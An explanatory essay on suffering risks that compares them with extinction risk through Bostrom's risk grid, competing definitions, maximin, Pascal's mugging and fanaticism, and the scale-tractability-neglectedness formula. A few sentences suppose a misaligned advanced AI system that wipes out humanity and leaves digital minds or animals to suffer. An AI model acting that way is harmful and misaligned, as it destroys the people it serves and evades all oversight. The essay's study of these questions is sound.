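# Why the worst risks are not automatically the first to prevent, and how probability, tractability and neglectedness change the priority of suffering risks

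## Suffering risks, and how risks are ranked by scope and severity

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all suffering on Earth so far. The scenarios in the literature usually involve a civilisation that has spread through space and holds power over enormous numbers of beings that can suffer. Those beings might be humans, animals or digital minds, which are possible computer systems, including simulated brains, that would have experiences. As far as anyone knows, no such scenario has occurred, and philosophers disagree about whether a computer could suffer.

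Two related concepts are extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, and existential risk, which is broader. The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It is a risk that intelligent life from Earth goes extinct prematurely, or permanently and drastically loses its potential for a desirable future. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes based on technological maturity, which he defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed (flawed realisation), or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects (subsequent ruination).

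Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, although people often understand existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction, as Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. A totalitarian regime that took over permanently would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* includes the possibility of such a takeover with little or no bloodshed.

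Suffering risks do not fit neatly into the four classes. A future full of misery would presumably count as a flawed realisation, but so would one of Bostrom's own examples, a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing. Bostrom judges a future by how much of the achievable value is lost, and by that test the two look alike. The reference entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* distinguishes between most existential risks, which would drastically reduce the number of conscious experiences in the future, and suffering risks, which are frightening because of the bad experiences they would create.

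### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, meaning how many individuals they would affect, and by severity, meaning how badly they would affect each one. Scope has five levels. A personal risk affects one person, a local risk affects a region or a distinct group, and a global risk affects the whole human population. A trans-generational risk affects many generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. Severity has three levels. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. Endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin anyone's quality of life. Crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

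These are Bostrom's examples, slightly reworded:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks, including extinction |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
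| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A fatal car crash is at the bottom right of the table because it is as severe as any risk there but affects very few people. Extinction is equally severe but is at the top, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations.

In a note, Bostrom adds one more step to each axis. A risk of cosmic scope would also destroy the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise in the part of the universe we could reach in the future. Hellish severity would cover states that are much worse than death on some theories of value, such as horrible incurable diseases. Suffering risks would belong in the region these steps add, but he does not explore it.

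Bostrom judges how serious a risk is by its scope, severity and probability. His grid shows only scope and severity, though he notes that probability could be added as a third axis. He says that risks become more serious toward the upper right of the grid if probability stays constant. By probability he means the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now. In this sense, an empty cave is risky for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. New evidence can therefore make a risk more or less serious without changing its place on the grid.

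Even at equal probability, the grid ranks only some pairs of risks. Genocide is more severe than the thinning of the ozone layer but smaller in scope, and the grid doesn't specify how much severity offsets a given difference in scope. The scope axis also mixes space and time, an objection that *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), raises against an earlier version. The personal, local and global steps measure extent in space, while the next step measures time, so a disease that stayed in one valley for a thousand years has no obvious row. The grid is a sketch that works well enough for telling very different risks apart.

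### Suffering risks as the far corner

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel discussed the blank margin. The organisation, then called the Foundational Research Institute, works mainly on reducing s-risks.

Daniel begins with severity. Torture for the rest of one's life, with no chance of escape, is arguably worse than a fatal car crash. His real-life example is factory farming. He says people commonly think the life of a chicken in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring the chicken into existence. Factory farming therefore belongs further right on Bostrom's grid than either the car crash or extinction, though its scope is far from cosmic. The grid does not include factory farming, and its steps of scope count only humans, so adding it also means counting animals.

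Daniel then turns to risks that would be worse than extinction in both scope and severity. Extinction would affect all future human generations and remove everything of value. These risks would threaten sentient life throughout the universe and add suffering to that loss. He calls them the worst existential risks by definition: "I'll define them to have the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity." The label is therefore not a discovery about the future, and Daniel later rejects the argument that such risks must come first simply because they are the worst.

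Daniel's formal definition is looser than the picture of a corner suggests. It requires only that the suffering be severe, cosmic in scale and far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. A catastrophe in a few dozen star systems could meet that definition and leave nearly all of the universe unaffected. Daniel puts the severity of suffering risks at roughly the level of factory farming, which is terrible but far from the worst possible. Outcomes that meet the definition can therefore differ enormously in both scope and severity.

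### Three definitions

At least three definitions are in use, and they pick out different futures.

The first definition is the one above, far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. The profile *‘S-risks’*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with nearly the same wording. A future can meet this definition and still be good overall on some views. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) human lives of normal length. Suppose severe suffering dominates one life in a hundred and the other ninety-nine are splendid. That makes 100 trillion wretched lives, about a thousand times the roughly 100 billion humans ever born. Counting humans alone, such a future would contain far more suffering than the past, even if every past life had been wretched.

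Whether that future is good depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering, and at what rate. Someone who weighs the two equally will probably call it very good. Someone who holds a view from suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering, will probably disagree. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), distinguishes two versions of suffering-focused ethics. In one, more suffering is acceptable only if it comes with a much greater amount of good. In the other, which philosophers call lexical priority, no amount of good can compensate for the worst suffering. Daniel considers a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. He thinks all plausible moral views agree that preventing the suffering there would be valuable, but disagree about how important it is.

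The disagreement also affects how the categories overlap. Daniel introduces suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks, but concedes an exception. For anyone who regards the three-quarters-happy universe as humanity's full potential, it contains a suffering catastrophe but no existential one. Extinction and astronomical suffering can also occur together. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an advanced AI system that wipes out humanity and continues technological progress in a world where animals or digital minds are left to suffer.

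The second definition, which DiGiovanni adopts in the wording of David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, refers to events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering rather than past suffering. Expected suffering is an average over all the ways the future might go, weighted by probability. It includes only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control, so it excludes misery on a planet that nobody could ever reach or influence.

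Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future has a 90 per cent chance of containing 10 units of suffering and a 10 per cent chance of containing 1,000. The expected amount is 9 plus 100, or 109 units. The bad outcome is about nine times that, so it plainly counts as significant. Now suppose researchers conclude that there is also a 1 per cent chance of a million units, and lower the chance of the mild future to 89 per cent. Expected suffering rises to about 10,100 units. Although the 1,000-unit outcome itself has not changed, it is now a tenth of the expected amount and arguably no longer a suffering risk.

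A literal reading gives stranger results when a catastrophe is nearly certain. If the 1,000 units had a probability of 99 per cent, the expected amount would be about 990, and the catastrophe would barely exceed it. The sensible fix is to compare the world with the catastrophe to the world without it, and ask whether the difference is large relative to the expected total. Here the difference is 990 units, about as large as the whole expected total, so the catastrophe counts again. A standard that changes with expected suffering is awkward, but it has the practical advantage of reserving the term for events that make up a large part of the suffering anyone could do something about. A mostly happy galaxy with some misery in it may or may not qualify.

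Under the third definition, a suffering risk is a risk of an outcome worse than extinction, which 80,000 Hours says is often what people mean by the term. A contributor to the forum thread *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks*, who has done research on reducing these risks but admits to having no perfectly clear definition of them, defines them similarly, as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale that is enough to make the value of the future negative. The two definitions are equivalent if an empty future has a value of zero. In the contributor's example, aliens in factory farms would make for a suffering risk only if their suffering outweighed the positive value in everyone else's lives. Under the third definition, the future with one wretched life in a hundred is still a suffering catastrophe for people who hold the lexical view, but not for those who think happiness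 can compensate for suffering.

How likely suffering risks seem also depends on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different probabilities for "s-risks" if they define the term differently.

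### Expected harm

A ranking that includes probability compares risks by expected harm, which is the harm an outcome would do multiplied by its probability. An accident that would injure 1,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening has an expected harm of 10 injuries. An accident that would injure 100 people just as badly and has a 20 per cent chance has an expected harm of 20 injuries, so it is the greater danger despite its smaller scope.

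The same multiplication can favour preventing very improbable catastrophes when the stakes are large enough. Bostrom applies it to his 10 quadrillion possible lives and finds that cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise writes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such catastrophes could plausibly score very highly. Bostrom states his assumptions, which include that a life usually has positive value, that the value of lives adds up, and that it does not matter when a life takes place. His calculation concerns the loss of good lives, and comparing that loss with the existence of terrible lives requires a further judgement that multiplication alone cannot supply.

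Most of the individuals who will ever live may live in the far future. People concerned with that future compare suffering risks with extinction risks because extinction could prevent those lives and astronomical suffering could make them miserable. Much of the work that reduces one risk does little to reduce the other, so anyone with limited time or money has to choose between them.

Daniel names three considerations besides scope and severity for choosing which risk to prevent first, and later writers have combined nearly the same considerations into formulas. Probability is how likely the outcome is on current evidence. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. The less it receives, the larger the proportional increase from one more person or dollar.

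## Why the worst risk is not always the first to prevent

In his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel presents an argument for working on s-risks and then rejects it. Its premises are that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks and that s-risks are the worst risks. Its conclusion is that the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. Daniel adds that he is not claiming anyone has made this argument about s-risks or existential risks.

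Bostrom's Maxipok principle may be the closest published view to always preventing the worst risk first. It holds that altruists who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Bostrom's argument differs, though, in that it multiplies stakes by probabilities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes Maxipok, arguing that many actions can substantially change the long-term future without changing existential risk.

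### Three meanings of "worst"

Daniel's conclusion follows only if "worst" means the same thing in both premises, but the word has at least three relevant meanings. The worst risk may be the one that would do the most harm if it happened, the one with the greatest expected harm, or the one most worth working on now, where another year of work would prevent more harm than it would anywhere else.

Under Daniel's definition, s-risks are the worst risks in terms of how much harm they would do if they happened, but the definition doesn't cover how likely they are or whether anyone can prevent them. The other premise, that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, is plausible only if "the worst risks" means those most worth working on, and then it is close to a tautology. To conclude that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do, one needs an argument beyond the definition that they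 are the risks most worth working on.

Even the risk with the greatest expected harm isn't necessarily the first to prevent. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, but the size of that expected harm is a poor reason to spend this year's budget trying to prevent it.

Daniel gives two limiting cases. If s-risks had zero probability, or if reducing them were completely intractable, it would make no sense to try, even though their scope and severity would be unchanged. Similarly, if enough people were already doing all the useful work, one more would add nothing. These cases prove that scope and severity alone don't make a risk a priority, but they are no evidence that s-risks have near-zero probability or are beyond anyone's influence. Between these extremes, setting priorities requires numerical estimates of probability, tractability and neglectedness.

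### A worked example

Suppose Risk A has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and Risk B has a 10 per cent chance of doing 10 units. The expected harm is 0.1 units for Risk A and 1 unit for Risk B.

Suppose new evidence raises the probability of Risk A to 5 per cent. Its expected harm rises to 50 units, fifty times that of Risk B. Whether to work on Risk A still depends on what the work would achieve. Suppose a year's work would remove either a millionth of Risk A or a thousandth of Risk B.

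| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | 1,000 | 10 |
| Probability, after the new evidence | 5% | 10% |
| Expected harm | 50 | 1 |
| Share removed by a year's work | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm prevented in the year | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

A year's work does twenty times as much good on Risk B, although Risk A is worse if it happens and has more expected harm. To match that, a year's work on Risk A would have to remove one part in 50,000 of its expected harm. A research breakthrough might make that possible, which would change the ranking even if both risks stayed as bad as they are now.

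The number of units of harm assigned to each risk depends on a value judgement. If Risk A is astronomical suffering and Risk B is extinction, people with different moral views will choose different numbers. If Risk A is assigned a million units instead of a thousand, a year's work on it prevents 0.05 units, fifty times as much as a year's work on Risk B. Values can therefore reverse the result by changing one entry in the table, but the other entries still matter.

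Daniel similarly thinks a person's values can provide substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks. But he doubts that any reading of "prevent the worst risks" as a pure value judgement is enough to support the argument. He says little to defend that doubt, and some well-known ways of giving the worst outcomes special weight might prove him wrong.

### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, maximin and related rules were the prevailing answer to how a rational person should choose under uncertainty.

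The philosopher John Rawls later built a theory of justice on maximin. He imagines people choosing the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own social position, wealth or talents. Rawls thinks they would choose by maximin. Each would judge a society as if they were sure to end up in its lowest position, so they would all favour the society whose worst-off member does best. He calls this standard the difference principle.

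The economist Harsanyi thinks maximin is a terrible rule. In his example, someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that starts so soon they would have to fly there. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if they stay and death in a plane crash if they go. A person following it must therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. They could also never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to make one's behaviour depend entirely on a very unlikely misfortune.

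He concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but he thinks this happens only when it does about as well as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best probability-weighted average result. When the two rules lead to very different policies, he thinks maximin always gives the wrong one.

Gray's lecture slides, *Harsanyi and Rawls*, list three reasons that Rawls gives for leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties between equally bad worst positions by comparing the second-worst positions. The reasons are that a rational person would be averse to risk in so important a decision, that such a person need not care only about maximising wealth or power, and that leximin requires relatively little information about people's utility. But Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether the assumptions that lead Rawls's parties to maximin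 hold for rational people in general.

Moehler (2018) defends Rawls differently in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*. He thinks people often mistake a disagreement about moral ideals for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out of the original choice to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi gives each person an equal chance of occupying every position to model impersonality. If Moehler is right, Rawls did not simply make a mistake about rational choice.

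This defence is little help to someone deciding which catastrophe to work on. Rawls stipulates that his parties lack probabilities, for reasons of fairness between citizens. A donor comparing s-risks with extinction has some evidence about probability, however poor, and no comparable reason to ignore it. Also, every society with any inequality has a worst-off member, so improving that position doesn't depend on an improbable event, whereas the victims of an s-risk will exist only if the catastrophe happens.

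Maximin would not favour ordinary work on s-risks. Suppose a research programme halves the probability of astronomical suffering, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The worst case is still possible, so by maximin the programme is worthless. Leximin doesn't break the tie, because all the other outcomes also remain possible. Maximin would favour an action only if it made the catastrophe impossible, and would then justify almost any sacrifice to achieve it. For example, it would favour a permanent ban on space travel if someone could enforce the ban for ever and it really ruled the catastrophe out.

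### Absolute priority for extreme suffering

A more plausible proposal is to still account for probabilities but give extreme suffering absolute priority, as the lexical view does. People who hold that view might seem able to skip the calculation, since they believe nothing else can outweigh extreme suffering.

The lexical view is difficult to apply because it ranks outcomes, while people have to choose between actions, and each action could lead to many different outcomes. No available action guarantees a future without extreme suffering. The natural rule is to choose the action with the least expected extreme suffering, which still depends on how probable each outcome is.

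Suppose a donor who holds the lexical view can fund one of two projects. The first is a campaign that will certainly free fifty prisoners from torture. The second is research that might help prevent a future catastrophe with 10¹⁵ victims, each suffering as badly as the prisoners. If the research lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10¹⁸, it spares a thousandth of a victim in expectation, and the donor should fund the campaign. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 10¹², it spares a thousand victims in expectation, and the donor should fund the research. Both projects address extreme suffering, so giving it absolute priority doesn't settle the choice.

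A stricter rule would give astronomical suffering absolute priority over all smaller amounts of suffering. The donor should then leave the prisoners where they are for any reduction in the probability of the catastrophe, however small. Harsanyi's objection to the difference principle has some force here. He imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the antibiotic because they are worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good. Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority has to ignore how much they can help each person.

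Even the stricter rule requires probabilities, because its followers have to choose among projects meant to prevent astronomical suffering, and some of these may backfire. A project might have a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one part in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by two parts in a million. On average it would raise the risk by 0.2 parts in a million, so followers of the rule should reject it.

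### Harm so vast that any probability suffices

The remaining defense of the argument is to accept that severity should be multiplied by probability, but argue that if the harm is large enough, its probability may hardly matter.

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is rational however unlikely it is that God exists. As the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* describes the argument, the reward for believing is infinite if God exists, while the loss is finite if God does not, so even a minuscule probability is enough. In the version Daniel describes, hell is so bad that avoiding it should come first however unlikely it is. But infinite stakes are a poor guide to priorities, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The calculation therefore gives the same result whether hell is likely or unlikely, and whether a way of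 avoiding it is good or bad.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows that finite stakes can cause similar trouble. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. At first Pascal has a good reason to refuse, because larger promises are less credible. There may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would honour a promise of 100 livres, but the chance that he would deliver 20,000 is much lower.

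The mugger then claims magic powers and offers happiness instead of money. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and would use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, which gives an expected 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal, who values each happy day equally and maximises the expected total, finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

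EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts the original thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* discusses a variant in which he threatens to simulate people and torture them, which comes close to an s-risk. The post suggests committing in advance to ignoring all blackmail. That may work against muggers, but it doesn't help with most s-risks, because they don't depend on whether anyone gives in to a threat.

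Some philosophers think we should accept conclusions of this kind. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends the claim that any certain benefit is worse than a chance of a large enough finite benefit, however small that chance is. In his opening example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Someone who maximises expected value should fund it even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion lives.

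Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but his main argument for it is that the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In research he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in another study people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

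Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the choice with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

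Beckstead and Thomas note that the same puzzle arises with suffering. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than one year for certain, and a chance of about 99.8 per cent of a hundred years seems worse still. If the sequence continues and every step makes things worse, the last prospect is worse than the certain year, even though it almost certainly involves no suffering. A person who accepts this would choose a guaranteed year of suffering over a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of something longer. Beckstead and Thomas call that attitude reckless. The alternative, which they call timid, is to hold that at some point a slight fall in probability matters more than any increase in the suffering. The only other option is to deny that the last prospect must be worse than the first if each is worse than the one before it.

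Timidity has odd consequences, though it may sound like common sense. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone raises the prize to 10,000 lives but adds a 1 per cent chance that it fails, in which case it still saves 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and removes one life from the fallback. After a thousand changes, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and no fallback. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, and so must reject a change that almost certainly makes the prize ten times larger and at worst reduces it by one life.

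The most natural explanation of timidity is that value has a limit, so adding more eventually makes almost no difference. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become any less bad. A limit would also make the importance of local events depend on remote ones. If suffering in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit of badness, a famine on Earth would barely make it worse. Wilkinson similarly objects that what happened in ancient Egypt should not affect whether a choice today is a good one.

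He also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that some guaranteed benefit is better than a tiny chance of any benefit, however large. If a smaller guaranteed benefit would be worse than the tiny chance, then multiplying all the benefits in that comparison by the same factor can reverse the ranking, even though their relative sizes and probabilities stay the same. If no guaranteed benefit is small enough to be worse, then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

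The debate about fanaticism is not over. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the view for bad outcomes, so that for every bad outcome there is some disaster of which even a tiny chance is worse, and examines the arguments from remote events. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality, but recommends an intermediate position that permits people to have no settled preference in such cases.

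Wilkinson claims that for every probability, some harm or benefit is large enough to outweigh it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that one particular harm is large enough to outweigh every probability. For example, if a catastrophe would do 10²⁰ units of harm and Risk B has an expected harm of 1 unit, the catastrophe has the greater expected harm only if its probability is above 1 in 10²⁰. Below that, someone who fully accepts Wilkinson's view can still regard Risk B as the greater danger.

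Causes other than reducing suffering risks also have vast stakes. Positronium research would bring about blissful lives, and Bostrom's estimate of 10 quadrillion future lives is an argument for preventing extinction. When two risks both have astronomical stakes, a person choosing between them still has to ask how likely each risk is and how much their work would change it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

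People who find Pascal's mugging absurd often want to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas trace this idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It would let Pascal refuse the mugger, but it might also let people ignore s-risks.

One problem is where to put the cutoff. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether it should be one in a million, a billion or a trillion, and admits that any choice feels somewhat arbitrary. A cutoff of one in a million would probably include risks that a cutoff of one in a hundred would exclude, and the idea gives no reason to prefer either number.

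A worse defect of the simple version of the rule is that its results depend on how finely we describe the future. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an s-risk catastrophe, and that it could happen in a million equally likely ways. Each way then has a probability of 1 in 100 million. With a cutoff at one in a million, we would count the catastrophe if we described it as a single outcome, but ignore it if we listed each way separately.

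Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, called tail discounting. It adds the probability of a bad outcome to the probability of everything worse. If the sum is below the cutoff, the outcome is used only to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into a million variants no longer pushes it below the cutoff, because the variants' probabilities are added together. But the cutoff is still as arbitrary as before, and they regard the result as an especially extreme and implausible form of timidity.

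There are also direct arguments for a cutoff. Nick Smith argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Since they may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, they may also ignore those with a probability close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new cutoff would need its own margin of error, and so would each one after it, until people could ignore everything.

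Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a very long series of bets, but that nobody lives long enough for bets with minute chances to pay off. This seems reasonable for someone thinking about their own life. Wilkinson finds it less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and across all those decisions even very unlikely bets may pay off.

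### Whether suffering risks are a Pascalian case

Daniel rejects the comparison between s-risks and Pascal's wager. He argues that the wager relies on speculation from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and that nobody can defend the claim that its hell is more probable than competing hells. Concern about s-risks, he argues, draws on the best scientific theories and much implicit knowledge about the world. One can use these to work out a probability distribution over possible futures, which could in principle show that the probability of s-risks is not negligible.

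That is a good reply to anyone who thinks s-risks are an arbitrary invention, but we learn less from it about how probable they are. A probability can have excellent scientific support and still be tiny, and Daniel's "in principle" does not specify how large it is.

The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability that one person's work prevents it. If s-risks had a probability of 1 per cent, nobody would call them Pascalian, but a single researcher's chance of averting one might be one in a billion. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this difference to construct a new version of Pascal's mugging. The mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint and, instead of claiming magical powers, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though infinitesimal, credence that an everyday action could affect the future of humanity.

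The EA Forum entry compares such long shots with voting. One vote rarely decides an election, yet few people regard the case for voting as a Pascal's mugging. The comparison works best when many people acting together have a substantial chance of success and each contributes a small share. Whether work on s-risks fits that description depends on how tractable those risks are, which the comparison with voting doesn't establish.

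### Adding up many pathways

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives a reason to expect the total probability of s-risks to be larger than it looks: astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, including animal farming on a cosmic scale, permanent authoritarian rule and the mistreatment of digital minds. If digital minds proved impossible, for example, the danger from animal farming would remain. Each pathway may be highly improbable, but we would have to avoid all of them to avoid an s-risk.

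Suppose there are ten independent pathways, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding each one is 0.999, so the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.999 to the power of ten, or about 0.990. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 1 per cent. If all ten lead to outcomes in the same range of badness, someone using tail discounting with a cutoff of 0.5 per cent would ignore any single pathway on its own but would have to take the combined risk seriously.

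The calculation is correct, but its inputs are easy to inflate. Splitting one pathway into ten more specific ones also splits its probability, so a longer list of scenarios does not by itself mean a greater risk. Pathways may also overlap. If a misaligned AI system creates digital minds that suffer, that future falls under both AI misalignment and digital suffering, and adding the two probabilities counts it twice.

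The most doubtful assumption is that the pathways are independent. Daniel names artificial sentience and superintelligent AI as the most plausible technologies behind s-risks, and superintelligent AI would also make space colonisation possible. The Center for Reducing Suffering itself says that technological progress and a much larger population could make suffering astronomical. Several pathways may therefore depend on the same developments, and would all be closed if those developments never happened.

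The ten pathways might instead all require the same precondition and be independent once it holds, with each still having a probability of 0.1 per cent. If the precondition has a probability of 1 per cent, each pathway must have a 10 per cent chance of occurring once the precondition holds. The chance that at least one of them then occurs is about 65 per cent, which makes the overall probability about 0.65 per cent.

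| Probability of the shared precondition | Probability of each pathway once it holds | Probability that at least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No shared precondition | – | 1.00% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.96% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.65% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.10% |

A shared precondition makes little difference to the combined probability of ten pathways if it is fairly likely to hold. If it is very improbable, the ten together can be about as probable as one alone. The total can also be ten times too high if someone estimates each pathway at 0.1 per cent assuming the precondition holds, then forgets to multiply by the probability that it does. If that probability is 10 per cent, the correct total is about 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

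Sharing a precondition reduces the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs but makes it more likely that several occur together. In the row where the precondition has a probability of 0.2 per cent, an average of five pathways occur whenever it holds. The expected number of pathways occurring is 0.01 in every row, so expected harm does not change if each pathway adds the same harm regardless of the others. Dependence between pathways therefore matters much more to someone who ignores risks below a cutoff than to someone who multiplies harm by probability.

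Whether pathways are independent or share a precondition also affects what people can do. If ten independent pathways each have a probability of 0.1 per cent, completely closing one lowers the total from about 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, and the other nine need separate work. If all ten depend on one precondition, preventing or controlling it would reduce them together, provided anyone knew how to do that without causing comparable harm.

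## Formal models of scale, tractability and neglectedness

Daniel's considerations can be combined into one calculation. The best-known version comes from 80,000 Hours, which adapted a framework by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that no longer exists. The starting point of 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* is the good that one more unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a dollar or a year's work. This is hard to estimate directly, so the formula splits it into three ratios:

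good done / extra unit = (good done / share solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra unit)

Scale is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved. Tractability is the share solved divided by the proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is that proportional increase divided by the extra units of resources. When the three are multiplied, the share solved and the proportional increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of resources.

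For example, a disease might take away a million years of healthy life annually. The world spends $10 million a year fighting it, and doubling that spending would prevent a tenth of that loss. One more dollar increases spending by a ten-millionth. Multiplying 1,000,000 by 0.1 and by 1/10,000,000 gives 0.01 years of healthy life per dollar, or one year for $100.

Because the terms cancel, the formula is true of every problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows this by writing the factors as derivatives. Their product is the marginal value of resources whatever the relationship between total resources and total impact, so we can't infer from the formula alone how future work will go. We could also multiply and divide by any other nonzero quantity and still get the right answer. The split is useful only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They often are, because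 we may have a fair idea of how bad a problem is and how much others spend on it, but no idea what another $1,000 would achieve.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, but now asks what share of the problem doubling the resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests this share might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow.

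### Where probability belongs

Daniel lists scope, severity and probability separately, but in the formula all three are part of scale, because the good done by solving a whole problem is the expected harm it removes. For Risk A in the earlier table, that is 50 units. Multiplying by its 5 per cent probability again, as a fourth factor, would give 2.5 units, which is twenty times too low. For a rarer catastrophe, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the result would be 10,000 times too low.

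It is easy to count the probability of a risk twice, because tractability includes a different probability, the chance that the work succeeds. 80,000 Hours gives a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certain reduction of 10 per cent, but concedes that someone averse to risk might not value them equally. If Risk A has a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and a research programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliminating that risk, counting each probability once gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.05 units of expected harm prevented.

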